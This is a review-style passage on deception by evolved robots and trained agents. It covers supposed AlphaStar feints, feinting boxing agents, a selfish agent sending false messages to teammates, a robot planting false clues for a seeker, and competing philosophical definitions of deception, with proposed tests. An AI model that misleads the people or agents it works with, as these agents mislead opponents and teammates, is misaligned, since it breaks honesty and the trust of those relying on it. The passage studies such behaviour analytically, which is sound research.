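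They also count boxers' feints as protean behaviour, but a feint misleads an opponent rather than just being unpredictable. If an animal turns left or right at random, a pursuer guessing the direction will be right half the time, whatever it saw beforehand. Now suppose the animal usually leans the way it is about to turn, and the pursuer has learned to rely on this. If the animal leans left and turns right, the pursuer is more likely to guess wrong than if it hadn't seen the lean.

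A lean misleads a pursuer only if the animal usually turns the way it leans. The animal also has to vary its feints unpredictably, or the pursuer will learn to expect them.

Standard theory assumes that players decide instantly, and Miller and Cliff argue that it therefore underestimates how useful it is to confuse an opponent. A real pursuer needs time to process what it sees and to change direction. Early simulations left out much of this delay. In Craig Reynolds's evolved game of tag, the vehicles had no momentum and could turn on the spot, so a vehicle that fell for a false move could have corrected its mistake almost at once. In John Koza's simpler chase, the evader's best strategy was to move directly away from the pursuer. Miller and Cliff planned experiments with richer neural controllers, including some with random units from which unpredictable behaviour could evolve.

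In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Protean Evasion*, Eifler modelled pursuers and evaders as particles moving at constant speed and compared how long straight flight, random movement and zigzagging delayed capture. This can show whether erratic movement helps the evader, but a longer chase alone doesn't show that the pursuer expected the wrong move.

Misleading movement should matter more against a pursuer that predicts, because the evader can exploit the pursuer's expectations. Even so, better prediction usually helps the pursuer. La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues trained pursuers in a war game with a system called SHADOW, which includes a model of the opponent's behaviour. These pursuers succeeded more often than six alternatives, and the opponent model was critical to their performance.

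### Testing whether a move works as a feint

Researchers can test whether an attack's opening move works as a feint by playing the attack from the same position with that move and with a neutral movement of equal length in its place. The opponent should be the same in every trial and should not learn between trials. The opening move works as a feint if it makes the opponent more likely to defend against the wrong attack and the attacker more likely to succeed as a result.

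An opening move might help without misleading the opponent, by bringing the attacker closer or giving it a better stance. To check for this, researchers can repeat the attack with the same opening move but make the opponent respond as if the move hadn't happened. If the advantage came from misleading the opponent, it should disappear.

In the example, feints and direct attacks both win 57% of the time at equilibrium, so comparing their success rates does not show how much the deception contributes. If the defender ignored the opening and always waited, the feint would win only 40% of the time. The other 17 percentage points come from the one-third of cases in which the defender commits early. If researchers instead banned feints and retrained both sides, the attacker's success rate would fall to 30%, so having the option to feint raises it by 27 points overall.

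Blumenkamp and Prorok compared a team with and without the selfish agent's messages, and Dragan and colleagues studied misleading robot movements. Both lines of work come close to this test, but neither involved an emergent feint.

### Feints attributed to AlphaStar

The best-known claim about learned feints is that AlphaStar learned to send forces to an area as a distraction, without intending to attack there. Park and colleagues' 2023 survey, *AI Deception*, reports this on the basis of a 2019 article by Piper, and adds that such abilities helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players. Chen, Fang and colleagues' 2025 paper, also called *AI Deception*, goes further and describes AlphaStar as manipulating the "fog of war" to show false troop positions. But the fog of war is the game's rule about what players can see, and AlphaStar could affect an opponent's view only by moving its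 units.

Neither DeepMind's announcement nor the main text of Vinyals and colleagues' paper mentions feints. DeepMind does describe agents that sacrificed two flying units, called Oracles, to disrupt an opponent's workers and economy. That attack did damage directly, so it could have been worthwhile even if it didn't distract the opponent.

There is also some evidence against the claim, at least for early versions. A distraction of the kind Park and colleagues describe requires splitting the army, but The Escapist, a games magazine, reported that AlphaStar tended to move its army as a whole. The professional player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz noticed this habit and exploited it. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* similarly attributes MaNa's victory in the live match of January 2019 to the program's failure to manage its units sensibly. Later versions may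 have played differently.

Even if AlphaStar did feint, it may have copied the tactic from human players, and reinforcement learning could then have preserved or refined it. Before reinforcement learning, its networks learned to imitate players in 971,000 recorded human games, and later training penalised them for straying too far from that behaviour. In a smaller experiment, removing the human data lowered the agent's rating from 1,540 to 149, on a scale where a bot that never acts scores 0.

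The claim therefore fails the test, because nobody has reported how opponents would have responded without the supposed distraction. DeepMind released replays of its early matches, which could help researchers find candidate feints. But a replay shows only what happened, so researchers would also need to rerun those positions with saved agents, leaving out the distracting move.

### Feints in simulated and robot boxing

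In *Feint Behaviors and Strategies* (2024), Liu and Peng built feints into multi-agent training instead of waiting for them to emerge. They divide a punch into reaching out, making contact and drawing back. One of their feint templates stops the punch before contact and reverses the movement, which returns the boxer to a natural position. The program first chooses a real attack, then looks for a feint that ends in a posture from which the boxer can start that attack.

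A feint also has to be timed so that the real punch lands after the opponent has finished guarding against the fake one but before the opponent's next punch lands. In Liu and Peng's demonstrations, a very short feint gained little because the opponent's guard was still up, and a very long one let the opponent hit first.

Each boxer that used feints had a second policy for them. Before feinting, the boxer simulated the next few moves with and without the feint, and it feinted only if the predicted reward was higher with the feint. The feint's reward also included a bonus for changing the pattern of states and actions in the match.

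Liu and Peng tested this with four learning algorithms. In one-on-one fights without feints, the two boxers generally received similar rewards. When only one could feint, it gained a clear advantage with every algorithm. In three-on-three fights, where teammates were rewarded individually, the only boxer that could feint outscored both its opponents and its teammates.

These results compare rewards with and without the whole feint system. The boxer with feints also had an additional policy and could look ahead, so feints alone may not explain its advantage. A fairer control would have had the additional policy and the ability to look ahead, but used only real punches. In the demonstrations, an opponent raises its guard to the wrong place, but the main results don't measure how often this happened or how much of the advantage it explains.

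Liu and Peng argue that existing learning methods can't model feints effectively because feints require active planning. The two-by-two game shows that rewarding only victory can favour a feint if feinting is already an available move. A feint is harder to discover if it takes a long sequence of movements, because a fake punch brings no reward until the right attack follows it.

*RoboStriker* (2026) describes humanoid boxers that learn tactics through neural fictitious self-play. A low-level controller handles balance, while a high-level policy chooses from a limited space of movements learned in advance, so the search for tactics doesn't produce movements that make the robot fall. A later version of *RoboStriker* (2026) adds an analysis of how closely such training can approach a Nash equilibrium, assuming each side learns nearly the best reply to the other.

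The boxers learned to slip a punch and counter it, and in a tournament among eight agents, the method won more often than the alternatives. But a slip and counter begins with the opponent's attack, so it is a feint only if the boxer did something to draw that attack. Whether the boxer did so can't be determined from win rates. Researchers would have to remove whatever the boxer did just before the opponent's punch and see whether the opponent still threw it.

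## Whether deception requires a model of other minds

A fighter can learn to feint from wins and losses alone, without representing what its opponent expects. This is deception under some definitions but only resembles it under others, so whether an evolved robot or a trained network can deceive depends largely on the definition.

### Intention to cause a false belief

Philosophers traditionally define deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. *An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception in People* gives the usual argument that this requires theory of mind. A deceiver must first understand that beliefs can be false, and must then watch the victim's reactions to see whether the deception is working. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations* cites experiments in which children who were better at lying also did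 better on story tasks that require theory of mind.

The main strength of this definition is that it separates deception from accidents. Someone who gives a stranger wrong directions by mistake misleads the stranger but doesn't deceive them. The definition also explains why human deception is so flexible. A person who wants to create a false belief can switch from a lie to a forged letter, because both serve the same aim.

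The experiments with children concern human lies, so they cannot show that every misleading signal requires theory of mind. Fallis and Lewis argue in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that defining deception as intentionally causing a false belief is too narrow even for people. A large bet in poker may make an opponent fold by creating just enough doubt, without causing a false belief. The definition also excludes fireflies and butterflies, whose misleading signals evolved without intention.

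### Benefit in place of intention

Functional definitions, such as Searcy and Nowicki's, require that the sender benefit from misleading the receiver. Fallis and Lewis explain why benefit can replace intention. If senders gain from a misleading signal, selection keeps it in use, so receivers are not misled by accident.

In *Altruistic Deception*, Birch (2019) objects to Searcy and Nowicki's condition for deception that the receiver's response would be appropriate if the signal meant something false. Fleeing from an alarm call would be appropriate if the call meant that poachers were coming in a 4x4, but the call isn't deceptive just because no poachers are coming. The definition therefore needs a separate account of what the signal means.

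The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper defined deception without referring to what signals mean. On their definition, which Birch quotes, receivers usually benefit from their response to a signal, and deception occurs when the same response benefits the sender at the receiver's expense in some other circumstance. This definition suits robot experiments, where researchers can measure responses and payoffs directly.

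### Skyrms's measure on a food signal

In 2010 the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a definition of deception based on probabilities. As Fallis and Lewis quote it, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state of the world or raises the probability of a false one. A misleading signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. The probabilities reflect how often each state occurs when the signal is sent, so the receiver doesn't need to have beliefs.

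Suppose there is food at 20% of the places a robot could visit, and robots light their lamps 90% of the time at places with food and 10% of the time elsewhere. The probability that a lit lamp marks food is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

When a robot lights its lamp away from food, the light is misleading because it raises the probability of food there from 0.2 to 0.69, although there is none. Skyrms decides whether the light is also deceptive by comparing both robots' payoffs with what they would get if the receiver knew the truth. The light is deceptive if the receiver wastes time on an empty patch of floor and the sender has more room at the food as a result.

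By the same calculation, the probability of food where a robot keeps its lamp dark is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or about 0.03. A dark robot beside food would therefore mislead others if they could see it and if robots usually lit up at food. Mitri and colleagues' robots could detect one another only by their lamps and mostly kept them dark at the food, so their dark lamps withheld information but did not mislead.

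Whether a light away from food was misleading depended on how the robots were spread out. In the earlier illustration, robots lit their lamps 12% of the time at the food and 30% of the time elsewhere, and the food covered 2.4% of the floor. If the robots were spread evenly, a light would lower the probability of food at that spot from 2.4% to about 1%, so a light on the open floor would correctly indicate that food was less likely there. If seven of the ten robots were at the food, and all of them used their lamps in the same way as before, about 48% of the lights would be at the food, so a light on the open floor would wrongly suggest that food was there.

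### Amendments to Skyrms's measure

Skyrms's measure can count an informative signal as misleading when there are more than two possibilities. Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left, on the right or absent, and a robot lights its only lamp whenever there is food on either side. The light changes the probabilities from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). If the food is on the left, the measure counts the light as misleading because the probability that the food is on the right has risen, even though the receiver has only learned that there is food. Fallis and Lewis compare this to a shell game, in which turning over an empty cup makes every other cup more likely to hide the ball, including the wrong ones. Martínez, in *Deception as cooperation*, likewise objects that functional theories, particularly Skyrms's, count some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

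Fallis and Lewis therefore count a signal as misleading only if it makes the probabilities less accurate overall. They also require the sender to benefit in a way that explains why it sends the signal. They don't require the receiver to lose, because the receiver's loss doesn't help explain why the signal is sent.

Under this amendment, a well-known case of mimicry does not count as deception. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that respond. Suppose a male has a 20% chance of being near a mate, a 5% chance of being near a predator and a 75% chance of being near neither, and both mates and predators always flash. A flash raises the chance of a mate to 80% and the chance of a predator to 20%. When a predator flashes, the flash makes it four times as probable that a predator is near, which is true, so the flash is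 not misleading. Fallis and Lewis accept that established mimicry of this kind is not deception, but hold that it was when it first arose. Birch replies that biologists regard such mimicry as a core example of deception.

Birch also points out that there is no agreed measure of accuracy. The choice of measure can matter even for the firefly, although Birch writes that all the usual ones count its flash as an improvement. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a predator, a 20% chance of a mate and a 79% chance of neither. When a predator flashes, the male's probability that it is a predator rises from 1% to about 5%, and any rule that considers only the probability of the truth counts this as an improvement. But the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for all the possibilities, gives a larger error after the flash (1.81 instead of 1.64), because the male's probability for a mate is now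 about 95%. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, Fallis and Lewis propose an account of what signals mean on which mimicry does mislead.

Peter Godfrey-Smith, another philosopher, counts a use of a signal as deceptive if it would undermine the receiver's response by becoming more common. Bluffing in the mating game does this once more than a third of low-quality males signal. Fallis and Lewis answer with a game in which females live on land, in water or in both. Land females signal "land" seven times in nine and "amphibious" twice, and amphibious females do the reverse. Males respond to either signal by choosing the beach, a compromise that suits both kinds of female. An amphibious female who signals "land" misleads the male, but males would still choose the beach even if all amphibious females did so. More honesty from amphibious females would undermine the response, because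 males who received the "amphibious" signal would start choosing the water if amphibious females sent it more than eight times in nine.

Birch's own definition depends on why the receiver responds as it does. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's response to it exists because that response is beneficial in some other situation, which the signal makes more probable. The sender must also use the signal as part of a strategy that selection has maintained partly because of that response. The receiver may still benefit. For example, adult pied babblers, birds of southern Africa, make a purring call when they feed their young, which learn to approach it. After an alarm, adults make the same call without food to lead fledglings away from a predator. The fledglings approach because they associate purring with food, but approaching may save their lives.

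This definition classifies both the firefly and the robot with one lamp correctly, and it doesn't rely on measures of accuracy. For trained agents, reward has to take the place of selection. The definition also requires knowing why receivers came to respond as they do, which experimenters can find out more easily for robots than for birds.

### Intention inferred from behaviour

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of deception that still requires intention but infers it from behaviour. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, illustrate it with a small war game. A signaller, which is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, either defends or retreats. A target sees this action and decides whether to attack, which is the better choice only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target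 doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

In equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller gets 2 points by defending, and would get 1 by retreating. It deceives the target because it meets three conditions:

- **The target has a false belief.** It acts as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong, and it would have acted differently if it had observed weakness.
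- **The signaller intends to influence the target's decision.** If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat instead and get 3 points.
- **The signaller doesn't share the belief.** It would defend whether it observed strength or weakness, so by the same test it doesn't believe that it is strong.

The definition is precise enough for a program to apply. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checked every possible situation and rejected deceptive policies during training. Agents trained with it learned the best honest policy in two small games, but checking every situation may be impractical in larger games.

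The test for intention is whether the sender would act differently if its actions had different effects. An evolved robot would not, because its weights are fixed, but selection would produce different robots. For example, when Mitri and colleagues evolved unrelated robots that could not see blue light, information suppression did not evolve. By this test, a single robot has no intention, but the evolving population has something like it.

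### Six cases compared

The table applies three of these definitions to cases from earlier sections. Its judgments about intention are based on what the sender could do once selection or training had ended.

| Case | Functional definition | Skyrms's measure | Intention | What fits the signal to the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light away from food | Deceptive if the sender benefits, which nobody measured | Misleading if enough robots crowd around the food | No | Weights shaped by selection |
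| Silence near food | Disputed | Misleading only if receivers notice the silence and lights are usual at food | No | Weights shaped by selection |
| Artificial animal's exaggerated threat | Deceptive if opponents wrongly give way | Misleading if the animal exaggerates more than others do | No | An inherited number shaped by selection |
| False learned message | Deceptive | Deceptive | No | A network trained through teammates' responses |
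| Decoy path | Deceptive if the observer acts on it | Misleading | Yes, if the planner can replan | An explicit model of the observer |
| Feint | Deceptive if it draws the wrong defence | Misleading if there might have been no attack | Only if the fighter plans ahead | A policy shaped by reward, or a plan |

Exaggerated threats show that the information in a signal can differ from its effect. When threats took little energy, most of de Bourcier and Wheeler's animals exaggerated their aggression by 75 to 100%. A signal of 200 therefore usually came from an animal whose aggression was between 100 and 114. A receiver that knew this would not be misled, but the opponents in the first experiment responded as if the level were 200. Skyrms's measure describes the information a receiver could get from a signal, whereas the functional definition considers how the receiver responds.

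A feint resembles the firefly's flash. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an attack, and 4/9 of attacks are feints. The opening move raises the probability of a direct attack from 0.28 to 0.56, and that of a feint from 0.22 to 0.44. If the attack is a feint, the opening is misleading by Skyrms's measure, because it made a direct attack more probable, but not by Fallis and Lewis's, because it also made a feint more probable. Yet in the earlier example, the feint succeeded 90% of the time against a defender who committed early. It is deceptive under Birch's definition, since defenders commit early because this works against direct attacks.

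The false learned message is the least disputed of the cases that involve no intention. The selfish agent used a code that its teammates had learned from honest senders, and it benefited while they lost. The case also fits a definition by the philosopher Gregory McWhirter, which depends on whether a sender uses a signal differently from the average sender.

### Where the fit to the receiver comes from

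A misleading signal has to suit its receiver. A blue lamp, for example, would be useless against robots that couldn't see blue light. In evolved robots, selection produces this fit. Robots whose controller weights happened to suit the others' responses left more copies, but the finished controller contains no record of why those weights worked. The artificial animals exaggerate in a similar way, each multiplying its aggression by a number it inherits.

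Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent learned to fit its messages to its teammates more directly, from a training gradient that passed through their networks. After training, it produced messages without using those networks. A path planner, by contrast, uses its model of the observer every time it makes a plan, so replacing the formula for the observer's inferences can change the next path without any training.

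Aitchison and colleagues' red player falls in between, because it used a model of the other players' inferences only during training.

### A hiding robot with a model of its opponent

Wagner and Arkin (2011), in *Acting Deceptively*, gave a robot an explicit model of the opponent it was trying to mislead. The robot hid in one of three corridors, and a seeker could search only one. The robot could leave false tracks, sounds or heat signatures. Each seeker had a different combination of sensors, from none to all three kinds, so false tracks were useless against a seeker that couldn't see.

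The hider chose its false clue in four steps:

1. It checked whether its outcome depended on the seeker's action and whether their interests conflicted. If not, it had no reason to deceive.
2. It worked out what the seeker would have to believe about the corridors in order to search the wrong one.
3. It used a probability model to predict how each available clue would change the seeker's beliefs.
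4. It produced the clue whose predicted effect came closest to the one it wanted.

Before each game, the hider could ask up to three questions about the seeker's sensors, which the seeker answered honestly. The hider escaped in 78% of games when it asked none and in 95% when it asked three, compared with about 67% expected if the seeker searched at random. Wagner and Arkin report 30 runs for each number of questions, with margins of error of three to five percentage points. Those margins are too narrow for 30 single games, so each run presumably included several. The result supports their claim that knowing more about the opponent makes deception more effective, at least when the deceiver can use that knowledge to choose a clue.

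They also tried the method on physical robots. The hider first learned which coloured markers it tended to knock over on the way to each hiding place. It then drove towards one place, knocked over the markers there and turned off to another. This fooled the seeker in 15 of 20 trials. The other five failed because the hider knocked over the wrong markers or missed them.

Wagner and Arkin define deception as false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, whether or not it is intentional. They hold that a deceiver needs knowledge of its opponent to be effective, but they don't claim that it always needs an explicit model. The knowledge can be implicit, and they argue that a camouflaged animal has this kind of knowledge of what its predators can perceive.

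### Buyers and sellers that model each other

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, simulated agents that reason about each other's reasoning. A buyer first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. A seller sees the choice and the distance to each fruit, then sets prices for a second purchase. The two distances add up to 10, as do the two prices and the buyer's values for the two fruits. The seller doesn't know those values.

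Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and the buyer values them at 1 and 9. A naive buyer takes the orange and gains 9 − 8 = 1. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 8 to this buyer and charges 8, so the buyer gains 1 again, for a total of 2. (This ignores the small amount of randomness in the buyers' choices.)

A buyer that models the seller can do better by first taking the apple at a loss of 1 point. The seller then infers that the apple is worth between 2 and 10 to the buyer, so its best prices are 5.5 for the apple and 4.5 for the orange. The buyer then gains 4.5 from the orange, for a total of 3.5.

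A seller that models this buyer infers that the buyer would take a nearby apple whatever its preference. The seller therefore ignores the choice and charges 5 for each fruit. The buyer no longer misleads the seller, but it still withholds information about which fruit it prefers. Alon and colleagues found that one more level of reasoning left the next buyer little room for further deception.

Deeper reasoning also has disadvantages. Computation grows exponentially with the number of levels, and agents can be too suspicious. In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious simulated agents wrongly suspected an honest partner of trickery and did worse as a result.

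Whether deception is emergent is a separate question from whether the deceiver models other agents. The buyers plan their deception with an explicit model of the seller, but their reward depends only on fruit, distances and prices, so by the deletion test the deception is emergent. Aitchison and colleagues' red player was rewarded in training for misleading others, so its deception is not emergent, and the finished player had no model of them.

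### Whether "deception" is a metaphor

One could object that "deception" is only a metaphor for what the evolved robots do. A controller with about thirty weights has no concept of truth, so it cannot try to make anyone believe something false. The word can also suggest abilities the robots don't have, as when journalists wrote that robots had learned to look for liars.

The usual reply is that a false signal has the same effect on receivers whether or not the sender models their minds. A robot that follows a false light loses feeding time whatever caused the light, and Piazza and Behzadan's defence against false messages requires no knowledge of the sender's intentions. Selection or training can preserve a signal because it misleads receivers, whereas a mirage misleads travellers but doesn't exist for that reason. Birch regards biological "deception" as a technical term, like "altruism",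 that should be judged by how well it guides research.

This reply justifies using the word "deception" to describe what happens to receivers and why the signal persists, but not expecting the sender to behave like a human deceiver. One testable difference is that someone who intends to mislead will try another method when the first stops working, whereas a robot that evolved to shine a misleading light may keep shining it.

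### Changing the receiver's rule

To test for it, researchers can change how receivers respond and see whether the sender adapts without further selection or training:

1. Fix the weights of a sender that already misleads its receivers.
2. Replace the receivers with others that follow a different rule. For example, replace robots that approach blue light with robots that avoid it.
3. Let the sender see how the new receivers respond, or give it information about them. Without any evidence of the change, even a person would fail.
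4. Check whether the sender changes its signals in a way that benefits it under the new rule.

If robots avoided blue light, a robot at the food could protect its place by turning on its lamp. Floreano and colleagues' robots probably would not discover this, because their controllers could not learn during a trial.

Earlier experiments come close to this test. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team resume its training, the selfish agent's messages stopped working, and it could not find new ones because its own training had ended. Liu and colleagues' goal-hiding agent estimated an observer's beliefs before every move, but its routes hardly changed when Cao and colleagues' observer learned to recognise them. An explicit model is therefore not enough to pass, because the agent also has to update it. Alon and colleagues' strategic buyer would also fail against a sceptical seller, because it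 assumes that the seller is naive and a single encounter gives it no chance to find out otherwise.

Wagner and Arkin's hiding robot modelled the seeker, but only within a narrow range. It changed its false clues to suit the seeker's sensors, without retraining. But every seeker treated the clues it could detect as genuine, and the hider's model didn't allow for a seeker that might treat them as false.

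Passing doesn't prove that an agent has theory of mind. An agent trained against many kinds of receiver may have learned a separate response to each, and a network with memory may change its signals after a few failures without representing what anyone believes. The new rule should therefore be one that the sender never met during selection or training. Researchers can also compare senders that are told about the change with senders that must discover it by failing. A sender that can work out what a receiver will infer should be able to adapt before its first failure, as the hider did after asking about the seeker's sensors.
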